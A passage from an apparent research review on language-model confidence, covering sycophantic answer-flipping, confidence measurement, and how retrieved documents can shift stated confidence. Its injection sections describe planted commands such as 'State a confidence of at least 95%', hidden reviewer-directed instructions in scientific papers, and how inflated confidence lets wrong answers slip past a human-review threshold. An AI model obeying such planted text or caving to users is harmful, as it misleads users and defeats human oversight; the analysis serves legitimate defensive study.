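Huang and colleagues report that low initial confidence predicts flipping. In four of their six models, answers that never flipped started with higher confidence than answers that flipped at the first message: 4.56 versus 4.20 for GPT-4o-mini, 4.55 versus 4.22 for Llama 3.3 70B, 4.91 versus 4.57 for Mistral 7B, and 4.63 versus 4.10 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

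The other two models showed the reverse. Qwen 2.5 7B's most durable answers started at an average of 2.85, while the answers it changed soonest started at 4.01. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 3.96 and 4.36. These averages pool three subjects, and the models gave way more easily on some than on others, so the mix of subjects may explain part of the pattern in either direction.

Asking the models to state their confidence lowered their average resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. The researchers had expected it to raise resistance, because people who state an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. The share of beliefs that GPT-4o-mini kept fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points. Mistral 7B became more resistant on two subjects. With no added persuasion strategy, its resistance rose by 36.3 points on general facts and 23.4 on medical research.

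Pawitan and Holmes found that models changed the fewest answers when they had just stated their confidence. Their result may differ from that of Huang and colleagues because Pawitan and Holmes left the confidence score in the conversation, whereas Huang and colleagues kept their checks out of it, so the model's earlier commitment was not in its context. Either way, measuring stated confidence under pressure also changes the pressure's effect, and the resulting flip rates may not match those from a study without confidence questions.

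Warnings also had uneven effects. When Huang and colleagues told models to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments, GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 95.0%, but Qwen 2.5 7B's rose only from 39.2% to 41.8%. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B did better when told how confident to be than when told to be cautious about feedback.

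Resistance alone is a poor goal, however, because a model can learn to reject valid corrections too. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only to resist, it lost fewer than 1% of its right answers to misleading persuasion on the safety questions, but accepted only 1.2% of valid corrections. When they trained it both to resist misleading persuasion and to accept valid corrections, it lost 14.0% of its right answers and accepted 70.3% of the corrections.

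### Yielding because the model is unsure

A model that gives way may be trying to please the user, or it may have had little reason to prefer its first answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two. They put each ten-option question to a model 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and measured how much the answers varied. If p(a) is the share of runs that gave option a, the entropy is

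$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

Entropy is 0 bits if every run gives the same answer, 1 bit if the runs split evenly between two options and 2 bits if they split evenly among four. The study infers confidence from these repeated runs and includes no stated confidence. The researchers then gave the model a four-option version of the question, took its answer, suggested a new wrong option and asked it to make a final choice between the two. The table gives the percentage of answers the model abandoned on two of the four question sets. "Certain" means an entropy of zero.

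| Model | Economics: certain | Economics: uncertain | Medical diagnosis: certain | Medical diagnosis: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.5 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8 | 29.1 | 39.9 | 53.2 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4 | 21.4 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 67.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 48.2 |
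| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 |

On the economics questions, the fitted chance of yielding approached 100% for Llama and Qwen as entropy neared 2 bits. The link between entropy and yielding was much weaker elsewhere, such as for Granite and GPT-5.4 on diagnosis.

A model that is unsure of its answer can reasonably switch to one a user suggests. Suppose a model gives B a 55% chance and C 45%, and a user is three times as likely to suggest C if C is right than if B is. The suggestion moves the odds of B to C from 55:45 to 55:135, which gives C a 71% chance, so the model should switch. If the model had started at 99% for B, the same suggestion would leave B at 97%, and it should keep its answer. A model that agreed only to please the user would switch in both cases.

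Guo and colleagues call it pure sycophancy when a model yields even though its answers had zero entropy, but their main experiment doesn't quite support that label. The message only invited the model to "consider this alternative option", so the user had expressed no view to agree with. Zero measured entropy also doesn't establish that the model is certain, because a model that picks another option 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of giving the same answer 100 times in a row.

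The researchers also did not measure how often an unsure model changes its answer when they simply repeat the question, so ordinary variation may explain part of the rise in changed answers as uncertainty increases.

A further test attributed the suggestion to no one in particular, to the user, or to a field expert, such as a panel of senior economists. On the economics questions, attributing it to an expert made Mistral and Qwen yield more even when they were certain. For GPT-5.4, the expert mattered mainly when the model was unsure, which is closer to how a justified shift should work. Olmo showed both effects. Gemma, Granite and Llama also generally yielded more to the expert. The study counted only switched answers, so it has no results on how confident models were in answers they kept.

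### How the wording of the pushback changes the result

Flip rates depend on details of the scripted objection that have little to do with persuasion. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, a benchmark that reported more caving when an objection comes before the model's answer than after it. At the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the early objection includes the answer the user wants, while the late one contains only the claim that the model is wrong, so the comparison changes both the timing and the content of the objection.

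The auditors added the missing version, a late objection that names an answer. They could then measure each effect separately, as the change in percentage points in how often the model's final answer matched the user's:

| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting before the answer instead of after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
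| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

When objections were matched on whether they named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five tests. In Llama's free-form test, naming an answer added 49.5 points at the weakest level of pressure but only a few points at the two strongest levels, where SycEval's own late objection already names one.

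Part of the effect of naming an answer comes from how the effect is measured, since a model that drops its answer after a vague objection may switch to a third option, which does not count as following the user. Tran's results still suggest that models switch mainly because an answer is named. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept after one repeated request, further requests corrected two, whereas stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. Every DuET-PD version named its target, which may be why plain repetition worked so well there.

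The position of a formatting instruction also mattered. Gupta and colleagues took an instruction to reply with a single letter out of the objection and put it in the original question. On the same 36 questions, caving rose by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 for Qwen3-4B. The wording differed slightly between the two positions, so they also moved a sentence in the free-form test without rewording it. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's caving by 5.1 points and had no effect on Qwen3-4B.

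These persuasion studies recommend three checks when comparing two objections: whether both name an answer, whether each instruction appears in the same turn, and whether the results separate moves towards the right answer from moves away from it. The second check applies to stated confidence because a confidence question is also an instruction about the form of the reply. None of the studies moved the confidence question to a different turn while keeping the objection the same.

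## Experiments with text placed in retrieved documents

Many applications give a language model documents that may come from someone neither the user nor the operator knows. A sentence in such a document could change the model's stated confidence without the user or operator noticing. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but apparently not the whole of it.

### How a passage reaches the prompt

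Retrieval starts with a search. A program called a retriever compares the user's question with a collection of documents and returns the few passages that match it best. The application pastes these passages into the prompt alongside the question. The model then writes an answer and, if the prompt asks for it, a confidence score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, describe the last step with a formula, which in simplified form is

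$$(\hat{a}, \hat{c}) = f(q, p_1, \dots, p_k)$$

Here q is the question, p₁ to p_k are the passages, â is the answer and ĉ is the stated confidence. Both outputs depend on every passage, so a passage that does not change the answer can still change the confidence.

A model may treat a sentence in a passage as a command because the whole prompt is one sequence of tokens. A heading such as "Context" can mark where the passages begin, but the text below it is made of the same kind of tokens as the user's request, and instruction-tuned models have learned to act on requests. Developers have tried to train models to give less weight to instructions in documents, but have only partly succeeded. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Text planted in files and other material changed the agents' behaviour in a substantial share of 41,824 runs, and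 greater capability alone did not protect a model.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) stress in *SearchInject* that planted text has no effect unless the search returns its page. In a follow-up test with 104 cases, they could not confirm that any planted instruction had taken control of the model, even without a defence. Experiments that put a passage straight into the prompt therefore measure its effect once retrieved, and overstate how often an attack would succeed if the page had to be retrieved first.

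A passage could steer a model's stated confidence in three ways. It could contain a command, such as "State a confidence of at least 95%". It could sound certain, with words like "undoubtedly" or "verified". Or it could make a false claim about the model, for instance that the model had already rated its answer at 95%. Any shift caused by the command or the false claim is steering, but a shift caused by a confident tone is harder to judge, because authors who sound sure may be right more often.

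### Telling a model how confident it was

In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when Llama-3.1-8B reads a report of its own confidence. They used eight retrieval methods and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the option letters, so their results are about token probabilities, not stated confidence.

Their method, conformal prediction, replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. The researchers first take questions with known answers and find a threshold q̂ at which the set contains the right option about 90% of the time. For a new question, one version of the method keeps every option c whose probability p_c satisfies

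$$1 - p_c \le \hat{q}$$

If q̂ is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15, so probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 would give a set of two options. A larger set means more uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the set sizes from this rule and a second rule based on the running total of the probabilities.

In one experiment, the prompt listed the confidence that the model had given each option on an earlier run. In another, the researchers swapped the highest score with a lower one, so that the list pointed to a different option. These are the results for the simplest retrieval method, which adds ten passages to the prompt once:

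| Question set | Accuracy (%): no scores | True scores | False scores | Set size: no scores | True scores | False scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims | 54 | 51 | 48 | 2.65 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| Python code | 86 | 86 | 83 | 1.69 | 1.48 | 1.76 |
| Descriptions of code changes | 76 | 73 | 67 | 2.46 | 3.79 | 3.12 |
| Scientific claims | 70 | 69 | 70 | 1.94 | 2.34 | 2.09 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40 | 39 | 29 | 3.54 | 3.74 | 3.65 |
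| General questions | 68 | 67 | 61 | 2.29 | 2.91 | 2.46 |
| News summaries | 37 | 38 | 38 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 2.83 |
| Claims in conversations | 72 | 71 | 68 | 2.05 | 2.40 | 2.14 |

True scores hardly changed accuracy but made the model more uncertain on six of the eight sets. (A figure caption describes a fall in uncertainty, but the tables and main text report a rise.) False scores lowered average accuracy from 63% to 58%. They also increased uncertainty on all eight sets, but on six of them by less than true scores did. The falseness of the scores therefore can't explain most of the added uncertainty. Testing a list of meaningless numbers in the same format would have shown how much of the increase came from the extra text.

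One retrieval method, RAT, repeatedly revises the model's draft with new passages. Its accuracy on scientific claims fell from 65% to 44% even when the scores were true.

Nguyen and colleagues compare the false scores to a prompt injection, but the researchers put the scores in their own prompt, above the retrieved passages, and left the documents unchanged. The false scores also favored a different answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a false confidence claim from the effect of a suggested answer. Accuracy fell, so some answers changed. Set size also depends on accuracy, because a model that makes more errors usually needs larger sets to include the right option 90% of the time. A researcher could test a false claim about confidence alone by keeping the answer the same, for example by telling a model that gave B a confidence of 0.60 that it had given B 0.95.

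### Passages that add text or sound certain

Liu and colleagues measured the stated confidence of two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two other passages that were irrelevant, on topic but unhelpful, or in support of a wrong answer.

Both kinds of unhelpful passage raised average stated confidence. For the irrelevant ones, this looks like steering, although the researchers did not hold the answers fixed. With passages that supported a wrong answer, average confidence stayed about the same while calibration got much worse. The problem here is that confidence didn't drop, as it should when a model can't tell which of three conflicting passages to believe.

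The rise in stated confidence after irrelevant passages may come from the length of the prompt. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested this while keeping the content nearly constant. The researchers took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens and asked the model to state its confidence in the partial solution. With no added text, 62.0% of the solutions got the highest possible score. Adding 128 tokens of irrelevant text before the solutions raised the share to 68.0%, and adding about 16,000 raised it to 90.4%.

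That text was not retrieved and contained no instruction, but the result matters for any experiment with documents. A long passage with a planted command might raise stated confidence even if the command had no effect, so the control needs a passage of the same length without the command.

None of these experiments changed only how certain a passage sounded. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by adding false claims marked "Verified" to web pages and leaving the rest of each page unchanged. It tested models that choose an action and return its probability without writing out their reasoning. Many choices changed, and when a model still chose correctly, the probability it gave usually fell, which is a reasonable response to apparent evidence against that choice. The added claims were always both false and assertive, so the results can't separate the effect of tone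 from the effect of content.

### Instructions hidden in scientific papers

The clearest evidence that models obey a document's instructions about what number to give comes from peer review. Some authors had hidden instructions in their papers, in white or tiny print, in case a reviewer passed the paper to a language model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested whether such instructions work. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and rated each on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept).

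Keuper ran each paper without an injection, with a sentence calling it "a really good paper" and asking for high scores, and with the reverse. The table shows how often each model recommended acceptance, and how often it gave a rating that was not on the scale:

| Model | No injection (%) | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) | Invalid ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
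| GPT-5-nano | 94 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 | 56 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 | 56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 | 60 |

Human reviewers gave an accepting score 43% of the time. Most of the models already gave accepting scores so often that the favourable sentence could add little, so the unfavourable one is the better test. It lowered the rate of accepting scores to 0% for five models. The three models whose rates barely changed also gave invalid ratings for more than half the papers, often a 4. They may have been bad at following any instruction, including the one about the scale, rather than resistant to injected ones.

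In these runs, Keuper put the sentence at the start of the user's message, directly before the text of the paper. A separate test checked whether hidden text would reach the model. ChatGPT and two PDF text extractors passed it on, but Google's Gemini website and a tool that worked from an image of the page did not.

In this task the rating is the model's answer, not its confidence in that answer, so a move from 3 to 8 means that the model has changed its judgment. The models' confidence in their judgments could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The review form also asked for the model's confidence from 1 to 5, and an order to give "high scores" might have raised that number as well, but Keuper's analysis is about the ratings. The experiment shows that a command placed with a document can control a number in the output, so the same attack could plausibly work on a confidence score.

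### Turning web search on

Search results can change stated confidence even if nobody has tampered with them. Kale checked two wordings of the confidence question and also gave four closed models 783 factual questions, first with web search off and then with it on. All the questions were about facts from before the models' training ended, and the models could search up to twice.

| Model | Accuracy (%): search off | Search on | ECE: search off | Search on |
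|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Search made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. The published figures don't support Kale's conclusion that it inflated the models' stated confidence and made them all systematically overconfident. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is only ever overconfident can't have an expected calibration error (ECE) above its error rate. With search, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 0.154 and an ECE of 0.27, so at least 0.116 of its ECE must come from answers on which it was underconfident. The other three models also had an ECE above their error rate, though the difference was tiny for Claude Haiku 4.5.

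Kale reports only calibration scores, not mean stated confidence, so we can't tell whether search raised confidence. The figures for GPT-5 also conflict. Without search, it correctly answered 237 of the 655 questions on which it later chose to search. Even if it answered all of the other 128 questions correctly, its accuracy without search would be 47%, far below the reported 75.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's figures have the same problem, so the results for the two smaller models are safer to rely on.

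GPT-5-mini searched on 607 questions. Its answer went from wrong to right on 246 of them, went from right to wrong on 26, and was right in both runs on 218. Comparing the model's confidence on those 218 would hold the answer fixed, but a rise in confidence could still be justified if the pages it found confirmed the answer.

### What a small shift could do

This invented example shows why an attacker might want to change the stated confidence and leave the answer alone. A system answers 100 questions and sends every answer with a stated confidence below 0.8 to a person. Twenty answers fall below that threshold, all at 0.75, and eight of them are wrong. The person checks all 20 and corrects the eight.

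Suppose a retrieved passage raises the stated confidence of 15 of those 20 answers to 0.85 without changing the answers themselves. The person then sees only the other five. If the errors are spread evenly, six of the eight wrong answers go out uncorrected. The model's accuracy doesn't change, and its mean stated confidence over all 100 answers rises by only 0.015, so a developer who watched those two averages could easily miss the attack.

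A probability cut-off can also fail when the answers do change. Li and colleagues found that many of the wrong choices caused by planted claims had a probability of at least 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.8 would not have filtered them out.

### The missing experiment

A search of preprints found no experiment that put an instruction about confidence in a retrieved passage and measured the model's stated confidence while holding its answer fixed. Direct commands from a user can move stated confidence by tens of points, and models sometimes obey commands in documents, but neither result shows how much a command in a document would change stated confidence.

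The experiment would not be hard to run. The researcher would choose questions on which the model's stated confidence starts at a middling level, so that it can move both ways, and would use the same retrieved passages every time. Only one added sentence would change:

| Added sentence | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None, with the prompt run twice | Ordinary variation between runs |
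| A neutral sentence of the same length, in the passage | The effect of extra text |
| A command to end the reply with a certain word, in the passage | Whether the model obeys commands in documents at all |
| A command to state at least 95%, in the passage | The effect of an injected instruction |
| The same command, in the user's message | How much the source of the command matters |
| A command to state at most 20%, in the passage | Whether confidence can also be pushed down |
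| A false report that the model had stated 95%, in the passage | The effect of a claim about the model's own confidence |
| A more assertive wording of a fact already in the passage | The effect of tone |

To hold the answer fixed, the researcher could compare only questions that the model answers the same way in every condition, or add the altered passage only after the model has answered from unaltered ones. Both methods would be worth running, because the second is less like a real application, where the model usually reads the documents before it answers. The results should include the average shift in stated confidence and the share of answers whose confidence crosses a cut-off such as 0.8.

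## Comparing stated and token-probability confidence for the same answer

When a prompt raises a model's stated confidence without changing its answer, it may also raise the probability of the answer's tokens. If that probability stays the same, the prompt changed only the stated confidence. Telling these cases apart requires a token score that doesn't change for unrelated reasons, but the score depends heavily on the prompt used to measure it.

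### What it means for the two readings to agree

Zhang and colleagues separate association, closeness in value and calibration. Association is whether stated and token-probability confidence rise and fall together from one question to the next, usually expressed as a correlation. Closeness is how near the two values are on a common scale. Calibration is how well either one matches accuracy.

As with reworded confidence questions, stated and token confidence can correlate perfectly even if one is always higher, and they can be close without rising and falling together. Suppose token confidence in three answers is 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and the model states 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. The two readings never differ by more than 0.02, yet their correlation is −1. If the model is right only half the time at these confidence levels, both readings are also far too high.

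### An early comparison with GPT-4

In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) measured the association between stated confidence and token probability in six models, most of them since retired. They asked each model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of the letter it chose. In a new prompt, they showed the model the question, the options and its answer, which they attributed to "a language model", and asked how certain it was of that answer. The model picked one of six phrases from "very certain" to "very uncertain".

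GPT-4's rank correlations between stated and token-probability confidence ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 across five sets of questions. An older OpenAI model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, had correlations of 0.25 to 0.40, and the original GPT-3 had correlations close to zero. Two small open models ranged from −0.14 to 0.15, partly because they often failed to choose one of the phrases.

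Kumar and colleagues also varied the confidence question for text-davinci-003 and concluded that their full prompt, with the third-person description, the list of options and the verbal scale, worked best. However, it gave the highest correlation on only two of the five question sets, and its average correlation, 0.31, was the same as that of a plain numerical scale. Correlations changed more on individual sets, from 0.29 to 0.40 on common-sense questions and from 0.37 to 0.26 on one set of science questions. Some of this is noise, since correlations for the same model and prompt differ by up to 0.05 between this comparison and the main results.

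### Thirty models compared question by question

Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, nearly all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, on eight classification tasks. The correlation between stated and token-probability confidence on individual questions averaged 0.135 across combinations of task, model and prompt. At that correlation, each measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

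Averaging stated confidence and token confidence within each combination before correlating them gives a much higher correlation on the same data, 0.48. But instruction-tuned models tend to score higher on both than base models, so pooling the two types produces a correlation by itself. The correlation is 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. These correlations don't measure whether high stated confidence on one question goes with high token confidence on that question, which is what a user needs to know.

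On individual questions, the two types of model compare as follows:

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and token confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance between them, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | below 0.001 |

Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation, though the difference may be due to chance, and their calibration was clearly worse. They were given different prompts, which may account for part of the gap.

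Correlations between stated and token confidence are low partly because both measures vary little. Token confidence in the instruction-tuned models averaged about 0.88 and was often close to 1 in the larger ones, while stated scores clustered near the top of the scale. The correlation tended to be higher where stated scores were more spread out. Both the spread and the correlation increased from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, and the standard deviation of stated scores in the 14-billion-parameter base models fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points out of ten. However, a wider spread also went with a larger gap between stated and token confidence. The correlation is also weak because, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the stated number is not a simple readout of the answer's token probabilities.

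The correlation also depends on the prompt. The researchers used two different prompts to ask Qwen2.5-14B for a score from 0 to 10. On a task about combining concepts, the correlation was 0.44 with one prompt and 0.82 with the other. On a task about cause and effect, it was 0.14 and −0.09.

For free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues replaced token confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across sampled replies. They sampled five replies per question and averaged the stated confidence scores. The correlations for ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia, but only from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage. The averages mix scores for different answers to the same question, so these results are further from a fixed-answer comparison than the classification results are.

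### What asking for confidence does to token probabilities

To test whether the confidence question itself shifts token probabilities, Zhang and colleagues removed it, along with the scores in the base models' worked examples. The table gives averages over all models and tasks, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

| Prompt | Rescaled accuracy | Mean token confidence | ECE of token confidence |
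|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, first wording of the question | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.140 |
| Base models, second wording | 0.413 | 0.596 | 0.129 |
| Base models, no confidence question | 0.405 | 0.617 | 0.122 |
| Instruction-tuned models, with the question | 0.367 | 0.875 | 0.286 |
| Instruction-tuned models, no confidence question | 0.370 | 0.881 | 0.294 |

In base models, asking for confidence lowered mean token confidence by 0.048 with one wording and 0.021 with the other. Both changes are statistically significant but small. The two wordings differed by 0.027, so the choice of wording mattered about as much as asking for confidence at all.

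In instruction-tuned models, no measure changed significantly. The published statistics imply that removing the question changed mean token confidence by between about −0.01 and +0.02, which rules out a large average effect, though larger changes on individual questions could have cancelled out. The researchers also did not restrict the comparison to questions with the same answer in both versions.

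This is reassuring for multiple-choice experiments that use one prompt throughout, but it is weaker evidence about free-form answers, where the model can begin its reply in many ways.

### One answer read after different prompts

Kim and Kang asked five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions on trivia, science, common misconceptions and exam subjects, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. The prompt asked for a short best guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers kept each answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong. They then changed only the text before the answer and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities each time.

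| Where the researchers read the token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| After the question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| After the question, with the model's reply begun by "Answer:" | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| After the prompt that produced the answer, with the reply begun by "Guess:" | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence, for comparison | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Using the prompt that produced the answers instead of the bare question raised the mean token score from 0.149 to 0.732. It also changed how the answers ranked, and AUROC rose in all 20 combinations.

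Average ECE hardly changed because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the full prompt. Which prompt gives better calibration therefore depends on the model's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.5, the bare question's mean score of 0.149 would be 0.35 too low and the full prompt's 0.732 would be 0.23 too high, so the full prompt comes closer. At an accuracy of 0.3, the errors would be 0.15 and 0.43, so the bare question comes closer. In the actual results, the full prompt gave better calibration in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 0.5 and in none of those below 0.5.

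These shifts can change whether stated confidence or the token score performs better. On average, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token score read after the bare question, but worse than the token score read after the full prompt. Kim and Kang counted a reversal as firm only if the 95% intervals excluded a tie under both prompts. By that standard, the better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under ECE and in 8 under AUROC.

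A developer can't reliably fix this by rescaling the scores. The researchers fitted a curve that converts token scores read after one prompt into calibrated probabilities, then applied it to scores read after the other prompt. This worsened the Brier score in every combination, by an average of 0.05 to 0.15 depending on the method and direction. The Brier score was only 0.17 to 0.20 when the curve was fitted and used on the same prompt.

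The effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, and most shifts were small when the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer. That helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found so little change, since they used lettered options and computed probabilities over those options alone.

An earlier version of the study, *Asking Is Not Enough*, used three models instead of five. It found a shift of about the same size, but its bare-question comparison slightly favored stated confidence on calibration, by 0.029. In the later version, the same kind of comparison favored the token score by 0.124. The choice of models can also reverse the average result.

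Whether stated or token-probability confidence is better also depends on its use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared the two for detecting unsafe or false content with very few false alarms. Token scores did better overall. At a 1% false-alarm rate, stated scores caught 15.5% of cases on average when the model reasoned first and 10% when it did not.

### The instruction matters more than the confidence request

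Kim and Kang then looked for the part of the prompt responsible, by changing it in steps. The next table gives the AUROC of stated confidence minus the AUROC of the token score, so a positive number favors stated confidence:

| Text before the answer | Difference in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | +0.134 |
| "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | +0.153 |
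| Instruction added to give only a short guess | −0.019 |
| Full confidence prompt, with "Guess:" in place of "Answer:" | −0.055 |

Most of the change came with the instruction to give a short guess, before the prompt mentioned confidence. This is probably because a chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence. If it is likely to begin "The capital of Australia is", then "Canberra" has a low probability as the first word, however confident the model is in the answer. Asking for a short guess removes most of that uncertainty about wording.

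Two prompts that both leave out the confidence question can therefore give different results. Switching from the version with "Answer:" at the start of the reply to the version with the added instruction firmly changed which reading was better in four combinations under ECE and three under AUROC. Switching from the added instruction to the full confidence prompt caused no firm reversals, although the difference in ECE still moved by an average of 0.113.

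Answers generated from a prompt also get higher token scores after that prompt than other answers do. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction and scored both sets after the bare question and after the full confidence prompt. After the bare question, the two sets had nearly the same token scores, differing by 0.008 on average. After the full confidence prompt, the answers generated from that prompt scored 0.187 higher.

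Some tests generate an answer once with greedy decoding, then score the same answer again with a cue added to the prompt. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step given the original prompt, so almost any change to the prompt may lower the answer's probability. Replacing the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from changing the prompt at all, rather than from the cue's content.

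Published comparisons differ in whether the prompt used to measure token-probability confidence also asks the model to state its confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 studies containing 15 methods that compared stated confidence with a measure based on probabilities or repeated samples. Nine methods obtained that measure with a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six with a prompt that did. Kim and Kang had to infer the prompt from the method in four of the 15 cases. Kumar and colleagues took the token score after a plain multiple-choice question, while Ni and colleagues took it after a prompt that also asked for a "certain" or "uncertain" label.

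### Answers that the researchers supplied

Stated confidence is also sensitive to what looks like the same answer. Kim and Kang put a chosen answer after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. They supplied the reference answer from the question set, another model's wrong answer, or an answer to an unrelated question. When they supplied the model's own original answer, this procedure hardly changed its stated confidence.

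These are the differences in stated confidence between answers to the same questions, pooled over all combinations unless the table says otherwise:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reference spelling minus another accepted spelling, where the two differ (trivia only) | +0.152 |
| Reference answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| Model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
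| Reference answer minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |
| Model's own right answer minus a differently written reference answer | +0.005 (not significant) |

Changing the spelling of a correct trivia answer shifted confidence far more than replacing a correct answer with a plausible wrong one. When the correct trivia answer was given in its less favored spelling, the wrong answer received slightly higher confidence, by 0.019. The models did reject obvious mismatches, giving answers to unrelated questions a mean confidence of 0.183, though these were mostly easier questions.

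A fixed-answer comparison should therefore keep the exact text of the answer the same, not only its meaning. If a cue leads a model to write "the United States" instead of "USA", a grader will treat the answers as the same, but the change in wording could alter stated confidence. Using only lettered options avoids this problem.

### How one experiment can give opposite results

After adding text that pressures the model, such as a demand for certainty, a researcher measuring the gap between stated and token-probability confidence has to decide whether to keep that text in the prompt when measuring the token probability again. This choice can reverse the sign of the gap.

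In this invented example, a model answers "Canberra" with a stated confidence of 0.70 and a token score of 0.60. When the prompt also demands certainty, the model gives the same answer, but its stated confidence rises to 0.80 and the token score rises to 0.85.

| How the researcher reads the token score | Before | After | Change in token score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both times without the demand | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 − 0 = +0.10 |
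| With the demand in the second reading | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 | 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 |
| After a bare question, then after the full prompt with the demand | 0.15 | 0.85 | +0.70 | 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60 |

Stated confidence appears to have changed more than the model's probabilities when both readings omit the demand, but less when the second reading includes it, even though the model behaved the same way in both cases.

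If the token score is computed from a prompt without the demand, it can't change, so the gap between stated confidence and the token score adds no information beyond the change in stated confidence. Comparing the new stated confidence with the old token score can still be useful, for example to find answers whose stated confidence has risen well above what the model would support without the demand. But that comparison doesn't show whether the demand affected the token probabilities.

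Reading the score with the demand does show this, as long as the rest of the prompt stays the same. In the last row, the prompt also changes from a bare question to a full prompt. That change has a much larger effect than the demand, so the −0.60 is mostly an artifact.

Even a well-matched divergence treats a point of token confidence as equal to a point of stated confidence, and the results above give little reason to assume that they are equal. Reporting the two changes separately, along with the prompt used for each reading, shows how much each measure moved, which the difference alone does not.

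### Which studies measured both readings under pressure

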